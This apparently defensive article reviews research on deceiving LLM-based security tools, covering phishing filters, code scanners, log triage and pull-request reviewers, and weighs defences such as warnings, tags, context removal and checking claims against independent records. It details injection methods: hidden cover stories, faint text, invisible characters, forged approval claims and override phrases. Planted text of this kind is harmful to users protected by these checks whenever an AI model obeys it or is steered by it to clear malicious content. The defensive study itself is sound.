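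Developers routinely bundle their own code with other people's libraries in a single file, so a large file isn't suspicious in itself. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 512 large files from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Depending on the model and scanner, 14% to 31% of the files were too large to scan. The scanners missed 28% to 40% of the malicious files, counting unscanned ones as misses. When a program first decoded, shortened and split the files, misses fell to between 16% and 22%. The researchers work with Socket, which sells such scanners. Their count doesn't separate malicious files that were too large to scan from those missed because harmless code diluted the malicious code, but it matches what happens when a tool lets unscanned files through.

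Attackers already use files of this size. In June 2026, they compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with more than 100,000 downloads a week, and stored the malicious code as a list of over 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5 MB file. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that scanners often skip such files entirely. The list contains no false statement about the code for a defender to disprove. But the software around the model can record how much of a file the model received, and treat a "benign" verdict on a fragment as incomplete.

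## Can a phishing page or email persuade the filter?

In tests, a phishing page can get past an LLM filter by including a sentence that its victims never see. In the main experiment, planted text stopped GPT-5 from flagging 40% of fake login pages when GPT-5's prompt was a single question. With a stricter prompt and a list of the real companies' domains, the figure was 0.3%. Criminals already hide harmless text in phishing emails, but the security vendors that report this haven't shown it getting an email past an LLM filter.

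### What the filter reads

A web page filter usually gives the model the page's address, its code and a screenshot. The code includes a title, a description meant for search engines, programmers' comments and scripts, most of which the browser doesn't display. An email filter can read the headers, the message and the markup that formats it.

Some filters collect more information than others. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks about 60,000 suspicious web addresses a week. It can read the page's text, inspect the screenshot or a single image, search the web, and follow links and redirects. By contrast, *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a filter with no outside check of the sender's identity. With such a filter, the attacker writes nearly all the information the model has about the email.

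### What the victim doesn't see

A phishing page can include a false excuse for the filter to read, such as a notice calling the page a training exercise. The attacker has to hide the notice from the victim, because seeing it would put the victim off. This is possible because a browser follows the page's code and shows the result, while a model reads the code itself as text. Koide and colleagues call this difference "perceptual asymmetry".

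The attacker can put the excuse in a comment in the page's code or in a hidden element. They can also put it in the page title, after enough blank characters that the browser tab doesn't show it. On the visible page, the text can be almost the same colour as the background, or in tiny letters inside an image at the bottom.

Koide and colleagues judged these methods stealthy without testing them on people. That judgment is safe for comments and hidden elements, which browsers don't display. For faint or tiny text, it is a reasonable assumption, since people rarely read the small print at the foot of a login page.

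Attackers can also hide words from a filter while leaving them readable to the recipient. In a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) followed from February, they put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so a filter that searched for the word found two fragments. Researchers had made this range of characters famous as a way to smuggle instructions to AI models, but the emails Microsoft examined contained no instructions.

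### Two thousand fake login pages

Koide and colleagues imitated the login pages of ten famous brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and gave each page an address made of random letters. They wrote 25 messages and made 2,000 test pages by planting one message at a time in each of eight places on each brand's page. Without planted text, the four models recognised all ten pages as phishing in every trial.

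The simple prompt only asked whether the site was a phishing site. The detailed prompt explained how to check the domain, the appearance and the code. A third version added the researchers' own defence, InjectDefuser. These are the shares of pages on which the attack succeeded:

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
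| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The rates count any answer other than a usable "phishing" verdict as a successful attack, so they are higher than suppression rates would be. One message asked the model to answer as a police dog. In a sample response, the model gave its verdict as barking and correctly explained why the page was phishing, but the attack still counted as a success because software couldn't read the answer.

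Claims of an innocent purpose, such as research or a security demonstration, worked best. With the simple prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. The detailed prompt raised the rate against Grok to 99.8%, so telling a model what to check doesn't ensure that it gives the results of those checks more weight than the claimed purpose.

In one sample answer, the model flagged that the address had nothing to do with the brand, but discounted the mismatch because the page claimed to be an academic experiment with dummy parts. It also cited the page's harmless links and scripts. The researchers had used placeholders for these, so the claim was partly true of the test pages and may have been easier to believe than it would be on a working phishing site.

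Koide and colleagues argue that their rates are lower bounds, because models know the real addresses of famous brands and a random domain is an obvious warning sign. That seems right about the brands, but the placeholders bias the rates upward.

Text in undisplayed code generally worked better than text on the visible page. With the simple prompt, Llama failed on 98.6% of pages with the message in a script or comment and on 63.2% of pages with the message in faint text. Faint text fooled GPT-5 only 5.2% of the time. Gemma largely resisted text inside images, perhaps because it couldn't read it. Koide and colleagues warn that models could become easier to deceive in this way as they get better at reading images, but GPT-5's result suggests that their judgement may improve too.

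All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Koide and colleagues searched a public collection of scanned websites for malicious pages with typical injection phrases and found no clear case. Such a search would miss a page that merely claimed to be a university exercise.

### Reassuring words in a web address

Anyone who registers a domain can put any words before or after it in a page's address. In bank.staff-training.example.net, for example, the registered domain is example.net, and its owner can add "bank" and "staff-training" without anyone's permission. These words are therefore not evidence that the page belongs to a bank or is part of staff training. A registered name that contains "training" isn't evidence of training either, because it shows only that somebody paid for the name.

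Koide and colleagues separately tested whether a web address alone could deceive the models, using 200 addresses and leaving the pages unchanged. Some addresses contained words about research, security education or web development, and others contained well-known phrases for overriding a model's instructions. With the simple prompt, the attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5, 33.5% against Grok, 22.0% against Llama and never against Gemma.

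None of the claimed innocent purposes misled GPT-5. All 40 of its failures were refusals triggered by the same override phrase. Most of Grok's failures also occurred because that phrase triggered a content filter, though a claimed security purpose sometimes misled the model. Llama rarely refused, and most of its failures occurred because the disguises misled it.

### A defence that supplies the real domain

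InjectDefuser puts the page's content between markers with random identifiers, which an attacker can't predict, and tells the model not to obey anything between them or accept excuses such as a research purpose. It also splits the page's address into parts to separate the registered domain from the words around it. A small model identifies the brand on the page, and the software looks up that brand's real domains and adds them to the prompt. Finally, a program checks the format of the answer.

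With these changes, GPT-5 failed on 5 of the 2,000 pages, each time because the planted text broke the format of its answer. It never classified a phishing page as harmless. The defence took about three seconds per page and cost less than a tenth of a cent in extra input.

Llama, however, still failed on 61.7% of the pages, although the defence was designed to supply the brand's real domains. The model explicitly recognised planted text in only three cases. The list of domains is one more piece of evidence in the prompt, and the model can still give more weight to the planted explanation.

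The test was also easy for the lookup, whose list came from the brands in the experiment. A real filter will encounter pages imitating banks and shops that nobody has listed. The lookup identifies the brand from the page's title and metadata, which the attacker writes. An attacker imitating a bank could leave its name out of both and show the logo only as an image.

Reading the brand from the screenshot would help, since the victim has to see it too, but faint text can still mislead the model. In another test, Koide and colleagues put such text on the page and asked models to name the brand in a screenshot. The attack succeeded in 5 of 40 cases against GPT-5 and in one or two against each of the other models. Some answers named a made-up university or company from the planted text. A filter that looked up that name would compare the page's address with the wrong organisation's domains, or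 with none.

Koide and colleagues tested the parts of InjectDefuser only together, so we can't tell how much the domain list contributed. All 2,000 pages were phishing pages, so these rates don't measure false alarms.

### Harmless text hidden in phishing emails

Real attackers seem to prefer adding ordinary text to inventing clever excuses. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe two phishing emails that their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, caught in 2026. One was a fake cloud storage renewal that hid the small print of an Adidas newsletter at font size zero. The other was a fake health insurance notice containing a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background.

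Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the text contains no instruction and makes no false claim about the email. The attacker hopes that the model will judge the message by the harmless text that makes up most of it. Large files cause the same dilution in code scanning. A newsletter that has already passed spam filters may also make the email resemble mail that the filter normally accepts.

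Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work," but said he could imagine a situation in which the tactic would. He had first noticed it about three months earlier and had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. Sublime's filter flagged both published examples and listed signs such as brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. This is only mild evidence that the tactic is weak, because Sublime sells the filter and an email that fooled it would show up only if somebody reported it.

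Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden stories and notes since April. The count covers emails that Barracuda detected, so it indicates how popular the tactic is but not how often it succeeds.

Hidden text can at least change how a small model describes an email. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* gave GPT-4o-mini the full source of a phishing email about an expiring password, and the model classed it as a request for action. After the researchers added hidden text, the model classed the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting. This is a single demonstration, and the model wasn't asked whether the email was phishing.

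Legitimate marketing emails also hide content, such as tracking images and a second layout for phones, so a filter can't treat hidden content as proof of an attack. Cisco Talos did find it far more often in spam, however. A better warning sign is a large difference in topic between what the recipient sees and what the source contains. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of the message and extract the words from it, which recovers "funding" even if the attacker has put hidden characters inside the word.

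*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) describes an attempt that looks more deliberate, also caught by Sublime. Below a long blank space, a phishing email contained small grey text that imitated data about the user's open browser tabs, followed by text in the voice of an AI assistant explaining how it uses such data. Scholten and Filar read this as an attempt to make the filter mistake the text for its own context, which would be structural mimicry. They say it could also be a tracking marker. The attacker may also have written the email with an AI assistant and accidentally copied part of the assistant's instructions.

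AI assistants also read email, not just filters. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient.

### Facts that the author can't easily fake

A phishing page can display any company's logo, but the attacker can't normally host the page on that company's domain. Many detectors therefore identify the brand on the page and check whether the domain belongs to it. Chen and colleagues point out that lists of brands and their domains are hard to maintain and fall behind as companies add new ones. Detectors also have no brand to check when a page offers a free gift card without naming a company. The check is also of little use for pages on shared platforms such as Google Sites, where strangers can publish pages on a domain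 that belongs to Google.

A receiving email server can check whether the sending domain authorised a message. One method, DKIM, uses a digital signature that only someone with the domain's key can produce. A valid signature shows which domain took responsibility for the message, but not that its owner is honest. The attackers in Barracuda's report set up DKIM on lookalike domains and hacked websites. Those in Microsoft's campaign sent their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation. Even so, checks that didn't depend on the invisible characters, including sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

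*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested prompts that relied heavily on whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both, the best prompts lost up to half their recall. The match showed only that the same person controlled the sender's address and the link. Comparing that domain with the real domains of the company named in the email would still have exposed an impersonation. Matching the sender to the link can also raise false alarms, since services like ActiveCampaign route every link through their own tracking domains.

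A fake login form has to send the password somewhere the attacker can collect it. A filter can start looking for that destination by following links, because the first address may be harmless. In the email that Scholten and Filar describe, the link began at Google Meet, passed through a domain with "nasa-gov" in its name and ended at a third domain. MemoPhishAgent examines redirects and linked pages and labels the original address malicious if it finds any of them malicious. But none of its five tools fills in a form to find out where the data goes. The data would often go to the phishing site itself, and then knowing the destination adds little to the domain check.

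MemoPhishAgent also has a shortcut that an attacker might exploit. It summarises each page in keywords and uses them to look for similar past cases. If it finds enough, it returns their majority verdict without a new investigation. The keywords come from the page's text and screenshot, so the page's author has some influence over which cases it finds.

Other systems gather outside facts before the model decides. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes SmishX, which collects redirects, the domain's history and screenshots. *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, by Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet, describes a program that does the same for email. The program compares the sender the recipient sees with the one mail servers use for delivery, reads the authentication results and looks up each domain's age. A model then receives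 these facts along with the message.

In a test of the output, about 200 people sorted real emails from a university into phishing and legitimate. People without help were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Those given the collected facts were right 77% of the time, and those given the model's verdict and explanation were right 98% of the time. The last group could have copied the verdict, which was nearly always correct, so the 77% is the better measure of how much the facts help people.

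An attacker who takes over a real business account passes several of these checks, because the domain is old and the authentication is valid. Sublime's June case involved such accounts. One remaining clue was that the target company had never received email from the sender's domain before. That clue would be missing if the attacker had hacked one of the company's regular suppliers.

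## How much protection comes from marking, filtering or removing context?

Removing an attacker's text protects an LLM code reviewer much better than warning the model about it. In one test, deleting the description, commit message and comments from deceptive pull requests restored every rejection that the deception had overturned. Removal is harder with logs and emails, where the text that makes a false claim may also contain the evidence of the attack. The studies that tested removal didn't measure how many extra false alarms it causes.

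### Warning the model

The easiest defence is to leave the text in place and add a warning to the operator's instructions. Wu and Nita-Rotaru told four vulnerability detectors to treat every comment as untrusted and judge only the code. They then let their attacking model revise its false comments for up to five rounds against these detectors. Against three of the four, the attack still overturned more than 93% of the original detections, about the same share as without the warning.

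The detectors often mentioned the warning, but two of them cited it and later repeated the comment's claim as fact. The warning substantially helped only Vul-RAG, which looks up similar past vulnerabilities. The attack's success rate against Vul-RAG fell from 95.5% to 42.3%.

Warnings may work better against an attacker who can't revise the text. With an ordinary review prompt and false comments in the code, the five commercial models in Thornton's study missed 14 vulnerabilities that they had found without comments. They missed only 4 when the prompt warned that comments were untrusted, and 10 when it instead had them trace data through the program step by step. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the models also gained about as many detections as they lost. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but a team should test it first, since Shahriar and colleagues' warnings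 made Claude easier to deceive.

### Tags, filters and limited answers

Pandey and Bhujang tested three defences for log analysis. The first put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data, not instructions. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder. The third kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the output to a fixed set of answers, such as three labels or three prewritten recommendations.

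These are the success rates of the planted text against GPT-4o-mini:

| Planted text and task | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and limited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all attacks and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Authority claim, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Authority claim, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Authority claim, recommended response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
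| Structural mimicry, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Structural mimicry, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Structural mimicry, recommended response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Limited answers have the lowest average attack success rate, but only because they did better than the filter against direct commands. Direct and encoded-looking commands made up half of the attacks in that average, and they succeeded at most 9% of the time even without a defence. Authority claims and structural mimicry succeeded on average 50.5% of the time with no defence, 33.2% with tags, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with limited answers.

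The average also doesn't show the results for labels. Tags cut the success rate of authority claims from 68% to 15%, but also limiting the answers raised it to 33%. With 120 attacks per test, that increase is probably too large to be chance, though the difference between 15% with tags and 22% with the filter could be.

Limiting the answers can't stop a false claim from misleading the model, because the limit applies only after the model has read the log. "Benign" is still a permitted answer, and a model misled by a forged administrator's note will choose it. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that forged authority leads to more "benign" decisions when the choice is restricted. Scoring might also explain part of the rise, if vague answers that didn't count as benign in free text became "benign" labels under the restriction.

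A fixed answer format still helps keep the attacker's words out of a report. In LevelBlue's demonstration, the model replaced the source address in a summary with a false one. If ordinary software had copied that field from the log, the attacker's instruction couldn't have changed it.

One weakness of tags is that they are only more text in the prompt. They did nothing to stop structural mimicry from changing labels, and it still spoiled three quarters of the summaries it targeted. Random markers like those in Koide and colleagues' phishing defence are harder to imitate, but they don't make a claim inside them any less believable.

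Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the fields that support any "benign" judgement. Software could then use the tags to reject a judgement that rests only on fields an outsider can write, without relying on the model to follow a warning. They didn't test this approach.

### Filtering claims instead of phrases

Phrase filters are best at catching text with a recognisable form. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, adding the filter to the tags cut the share of summaries spoiled by structural mimicry from 75% to 27%. The filter did not reduce the success of authority claims against labels, and it would have nothing to match in a plain scanner name.

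Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a filter in which a separate model checks each comment's claims against the visible code and removes comments it can't confirm before the detector reads the file. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of the attacks evaded this filter, depending on the detector, which was the most consistent result of any defence they tested.

However, the filter had an easier test than the other defences. Wu and Nita-Rotaru replayed the attacker's strongest comments from earlier runs and didn't let the attacker revise them against the filter. They had also told the attacking model to make claims that nobody could disprove from the file, which is the kind the filter was built to remove. An attacker who knew about the filter could write false claims that look checkable. More comments might then get through, but the detector would also be more likely to disprove them.

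Filtering rules can create weaknesses. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of software that runs AI models to find vulnerabilities, describes tools that discard material because of markers in the code. One drops a finding if the code has a comment meant to suppress a conventional analyser's warning. Another skips a whole file if a label for machine-generated code appears anywhere in the file's changes. An attacker can exploit these rules by adding a marker, without having to persuade the model of anything. Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool, follows a safer rule and drops a finding only on evidence from the source code.

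### Neutral names and no comments

After its experiment with false safety notices, Cloudflare recommended going further and removing names and comments. Its advice was to:

- replace variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1"
- remove comments before analysis
- prioritise working code over boilerplate and known libraries when a script is too long
- ask narrow questions, such as whether the script is a phishing page
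- compare claims of safety with what the code does

Cloudflare gives no test results for any of these measures.

Neutral renaming should help against misleading variable names, which survived in most of Guzmán Lorenzo's tests. It doesn't affect comments or messages inside the program, and it also removes accurate names, so the model has to work out that "variable7" holds a password. A log tool could similarly replace each user agent with a code, using the same code every time. The model could still see that one program made 400 requests, but not the program's reassuring name.

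Cloudflare's experiment only weakly supports its claim that comment removal is "highly effective". Perfect removal would restore each original script, so the results on the originals show what removal could achieve. On average, models flagged the originals about as often as the scripts with 20 notices, and less often than those with 1,000.

Obvious deception can also be a useful warning sign. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Claude Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive or manipulative in about a quarter of its reviews. A tool that deletes the submitter's text loses that clue. It could check the text separately for deception before deleting it, and use the result only to raise suspicion.

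Thornton advises against removing comments because weaker models rely on them. His main example is DeepSeek, which detected 93% of vulnerabilities when the code had false comments and 89% after he removed them. Removing false comments is a strange way to measure the loss of useful context, and the difference between the two rates was small enough to be due to chance.

His study also makes a better comparison, between programs with truthful comments and the same programs with no comments. The truthful comments raised detection by three points for DeepSeek and by about one point for three other models, and made no difference for the fifth. These comments included explicit warnings about the vulnerability, so ordinary honest comments would probably have helped less.

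Stripping comments therefore seems to reduce detection only slightly in short, self-contained programs. It may reduce it more in large projects, where a comment can explain how distant parts of the code relate to each other. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected complete removal for this reason, citing earlier research in which comments improved detection, but they didn't measure how much detection worsens without them.

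### Removing everything the submitter wrote

The best evidence for removal comes from *When AI Agrees Too Much*. After the attackers' revised descriptions had got 32 of 33 vulnerable changes approved, the researchers deleted different parts of the accompanying text and ran the reviews again:

| What the researchers removed | Claude Code accepted | CodeRabbit accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
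| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

The counts for removing only the description include three unclear verdicts that neither approved nor rejected the change.

Removing only the description stopped most of the attacks on Claude Code but few of those on CodeRabbit. Without the description, one vulnerable change still got past CodeRabbit when its comments remained, and a different one did when its commit message remained. A defence may therefore fail if it leaves an attacker even one place to put a convincing explanation.

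After the researchers removed all three, only four changes still passed, and those four had also passed with a plain description and no deception. Removal therefore undid the effect of the false text but didn't make the reviewers better at finding vulnerabilities. It also wouldn't stop attackers who revise the code itself, as those in Gong and colleagues' study did, or who choose misleading names in it.

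The test included no honest pull requests, so the results don't show how often removing descriptions would lead a reviewer to reject good work. This may happen when a strange-looking change is necessary and only the description explains why.

Removing context is well suited to code review, because deleting a program's description and comments leaves the working code as evidence. In a web server's log, the requested address or user agent that contains a false explanation may also contain the attacker's database commands, so deleting every field that an outsider can write would delete much of the evidence of an attack. Deleting the text of a phishing email would also remove evidence, since the wording is part of what makes it phishing.

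### Judging the evidence first

A tool could avoid some of this loss by judging the evidence before it reads the explanation. This is appealing for code because the detector can reach a first verdict without the comments and still use them afterwards.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two ways to get a verdict based only on the code before the detector considers the comments. In the first, the detector read the code and comments together but had to write down that verdict first. In the second, a separate model call analysed the code with the comments removed, and the detector then received that analysis along with the full file. In both, the detector was supposed to change the first verdict only if it found a real mistake in the reasoning.

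The table gives the share of original detections that the attack overturned after up to five rounds of revision:

| Detector | No defence | Warning only | Code first, same call | Code first, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.2% |

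Asking for a code-only verdict in the same call hardly helped three of the detectors, probably because the model had already read the comments. Asking for it in a separate call stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R and about half of those on OpenVul. It did little for VulTrial, in which copies of the model debate and could overturn the first verdict. It helped Vul-RAG no more than a simple warning did, because the detector then ran a new search that could return evidence against the first analysis.

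Reading in the right order therefore isn't enough if a later step can easily overturn the first verdict. A stricter rule is to let context add findings but never remove them. Thornton tested this by reviewing each program with and without comments and keeping every finding from either review, so a false comment couldn't remove anything found in the review without comments.

This approach detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities, at twice the cost of a single review. It recovered 20 of the 57 detections that the models had missed under false comments, while stripping comments alone recovered 17. The 96.1% is hard to compare with the undefended rate because the two probably cover different mixes of programs. Another defence in the same test recovered none of the 57 and still had a higher detection rate than the undefended models.

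The drawback of the stricter rule is that an honest explanation can no longer clear a false alarm. Thornton didn't measure false positives. A software project may accept some extra alarms on code that handles passwords or payments, but alert triage can tolerate far fewer because real attacks are so rare. For triage, it seems more sensible to treat a disagreement between the two readings as a reason to check the explanation.

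### How to test a defence

A fair test changes the accompanying text but keeps the evidence the same, as *SEVRA-BENCH* does. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 model was most easily deceived by claims that a code change had already been approved. It rejected over 80% of the same code changes under other descriptions, which is good evidence that the text caused those failures rather than the difficulty of the code.

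*SEVRA-BENCH* contains only malicious pull requests, however, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect rejection rate. To find out what a defence costs, the test also needs harmless items:

| Item | Accompanying text | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Plain | Ordinary misses |
| Malicious | Deceptive | Misses caused by the deception |
| Harmless | Plain | Ordinary false alarms |
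| Harmless | An honest explanation | False alarms caused by ignoring or removing useful context |
| Harmless | Text resembling the attacker's | Whether the tool reacts to the wording instead of the evidence |

The team should run all five with the defence on and off. Some of the harmless items, such as a real scan by the company's own scanner, should look suspicious without their explanation. Otherwise, removing context will appear to have no drawbacks.

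The choice of malicious items can also distort the results. To make its test harder, *SEVRA-BENCH* kept only the pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models, then included both models in the final comparison. This makes those two look worse than they would on a fresh sample. The vulnerabilities were also public, so some models may have seen the original reports in training, a problem that new or private examples avoid.

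Testing each item once isn't enough, because a model can change its verdict on identical input. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, a false safety comment made RepoAudit, an AI code-auditing agent, drop a real finding in one of three runs. If a comment fools the tool a third of the time, a single run has a 67% chance of missing the problem, but the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is less than 2%.

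The attacker in the test should also know about the defence and have time to work around it, because testing only with attacks written for the undefended tool can greatly overestimate protection. Against Wu and Nita-Rotaru's separate code-only analysis, comments written for the undefended OpenVul succeeded 18.3% of the time, and 49.6% after the attacker revised them against the defence. For VulTrial, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 96.2%.

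Repeated attempts can succeed by luck, so the test also needs controls like those in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, which gave the attacker extra attempts but no feedback. Running such controls with the defence on would show whether the attacker had found a way around it or just had more chances.

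## How can a tool check a claim against independent records?

A tool can check a claim by looking for a record that should exist if the claim is true and that the person making the claim can't create or change. For example, if a user agent names the company's scanner, the tool can check the scanner's schedule to see whether it was running at the time. This can expose a lie that contains no command or suspicious wording. It can also show that activity resembling an attack is harmless, which deleting the claim can't do.

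### From the claim to the record

Suppose a log entry full of hostile requests includes a note that they belong to a penetration test approved by the security team. A tool could check the note in five steps:

1. Extract each claim. The note makes three: a test is under way, the security team approved it, and these requests are part of it.
2. Name the record that should exist if the claim is true, here an entry in the company's register of tests.
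3. Fetch the record from a source that the claimant can't write.
4. Match identity, time and scope: the tester's network address, the dates, and the machines that the test covers.
5. Mark the claim confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed.

If the records confirm a claim, the tool counts it as evidence. If they neither confirm nor contradict it, the tool judges the requests as if the note weren't there. If they contradict it, the tool raises the alert's severity so that somebody looks at it sooner. The activity may still be harmless, since a tester may have moved to a new address without telling anyone.

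The tool should search for the record using facts the defender observed, such as the machine and the time. One of the cover stories that worked in Canale's experiment cited a ticket number. A tool that opens whichever ticket the attacker cites may find a genuine approval for work on a different machine. The tool can avoid this problem by searching the ticket system for the affected machine, or by requiring the ticket's scope to strictly match what the defender observed.

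A missing record contradicts a claim only if the register is reliably complete. If the company's scanner logs every scan, a missing entry contradicts the claim that the scanner sent the requests. If staff fill in a register by hand and often forget, a missing entry only leaves the claim unconfirmed. The team should decide in advance which registers are complete enough to contradict a claim, because if the model decided this for each alert, a good cover story could influence its decision.

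These are suitable records for six common claims:

| Claim | Record to fetch | What has to match | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user agent names a search engine's crawler | Reverse and forward DNS lookups, published address ranges, or a signature on the request | The sender's address or key, and the type of crawler | Whether the request is harmless |
| A program has a trusted name | Its digital signature, its folder, and the program that started it (its parent process) | The expected publisher, folder and parent | Whether an intruder is misusing the genuine program |
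| The activity is an approved security test | The register of tests | Addresses, target machines and dates | Whether an intruder controls the tester's machine |
| A scan passed | The build system's own result | The right scanner, this exact version of the code, and a completed run | Flaws that the scanner can't find |
| A named person wrote the code | The signature on the commit | The signer and the named author | Whether the author is honest |
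| A package comes from a certain project | The package registry's attestation, a signed statement of how somebody built the package | The expected project and build process | Whether an attacker was inside that process |

### Crawlers, programs and security tests

Google publishes a procedure for checking whether a request came from one of its crawlers. It uses DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A reverse lookup turns the request's logged address into a name, which must belong to googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com. A forward lookup must then turn that name back into the same address. The second lookup is necessary because an attacker who controls an address can make the reverse lookup return a googlebot.com name, but only Google can make that name lead back to the attacker's address.

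A request can pass both lookups without coming from Googlebot. When a website hosted on Google's cloud service fetches a page for one of its users, the request's address can resolve to googleusercontent.com. So when a user agent names Googlebot, the tool should accept only a hostname under googlebot.com or an address on the list that Google publishes for its common crawlers, because a match with the procedure's other domains doesn't show that the request came from Googlebot.

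Address lists are also weak because many crawlers run on rented cloud machines, where the cloud company owns the address and little connects it to the business renting it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that crawlers sign their requests instead. Each request would include a link to the crawler operator's published keys, which the server would fetch to check the signature. Until the server does this, the link is "a claim rather than an identity", because the sender can write any link.

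The proposal also describes how a server could verify a signature correctly and still credit the wrong sender. An attacker could publish a key on their own website, and the server would store it after an ordinary visit. The attacker could then sign another request with the same key but link to a famous crawler's website. A server that looks up only the key would find it, accept the signature and attribute the request to the famous crawler. Servers must therefore look up the link and the key as a pair.

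If a signature covers only the name of the destination site, anyone who observes it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Their proposal is a working draft from September 2026 and may still change. It is meant to help honest crawlers identify themselves, so a valid signature doesn't show that a crawler is harmless or has permission to visit the site.

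A tool can check a program's name against monitoring software's records of where the program is located and what started it. The genuine svchost.exe normally runs from a Windows system folder and is started by the Windows service manager, so a file of that name in a downloads folder fails the check. The tool should also compare the publisher in the digital signature with the expected one, because attackers can sign malware too. The monitoring software should send its records to another system immediately, since an intruder with administrator rights can change records kept on the machine.

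A register of security tests needs enough detail for the tool to tell the testers from everyone else. If an entry contains only "penetration test, 5–9 October", any attack that week would match it. The entry should also list the testers' addresses and the target machines. The tool must take the sender's address from the network connection. Some servers instead copy it from a header that intermediaries use to pass along the original address, but an attacker may be able to write that header too.

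### "Scan passed" and the author's name

A commit message can list scans that never ran, as the forged messages in Shahriar and colleagues' attack did. A tool can look for those scans in the build system's own results, but these can also be forged in some cases. According to GitHub's help page *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the result of any check in it. The attacker in that experiment was a contributor with commit access, so a "passed" mark on GitHub might not, by itself, have been an independent record.

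GitHub's *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app* (2021) describes a setting that lets a project name the application that must supply a required status check's result. GitHub then blocks the merge if a person or another application supplies it. Checks that were required before the setting existed still accept results from any application until someone changes them. A review tool should therefore look at which application reported the result.

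The tool should also confirm that the scan ran on the exact commit under review. GitHub reports a skipped job as a success, so a scan that never examined the code can look the same as one that found nothing wrong. A scan of an earlier commit doesn't cover lines that the attacker added later.

Git doesn't check the author name on a commit. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains that users can also set the committer, the person who recorded the change. A digital signature can tie the commit to somebody's key, and GitHub then labels the commit "Verified".

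GitHub's "Verified" label doesn't necessarily confirm a commit's author. Under the rules in GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a contributor can sign a commit with their own key while naming someone else as its author. The label changes to "Partially verified" only if the named author has turned on the optional vigilant mode. A tool that reads only the label could accept a stranger's code under a famous maintainer's name, so it needs to compare the signer with the named author.

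The label also stays if the key's owner later revokes the key. This is sensible for old commits by people who have since left a project, but a commit that a thief signed with a stolen key also keeps its label. GitHub stores the time of each verification, so a tool can look for commits verified after the date of the theft.

An unsigned commit usually means only that the author's identity is unconfirmed. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research that found 95.4% of users didn't sign their commits. GitHub's "rebase and merge" option also creates new copies of commits without verifying signatures, so even careful authors can end up with unsigned code. A missing signature deserves more attention when the named author has signed everything else for years.

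### Accurate records of a compromised build

Attestations can reveal that control of a package has changed. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a package whose releases have always come from one project but suddenly come from another or have no attestation. The same page warns that an attestation shows where a package came from but not whether to trust it, as an attack in May 2026 demonstrated.

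*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind the SLSA standards for secure software builds, describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a real software project. They opened a pull request, and a badly configured automatic process ran its code with the project's own permissions. That code planted malicious files in a shared store of reusable components. When TanStack's release process later loaded them, the files copied a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

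The attestations were valid and accurate. They named the correct repository, release process and build service, so a tool that compared them with the expected values would have found that they matched. The false claim was that TanStack had intended to release this code, and the attestations contained no information about whether it had.

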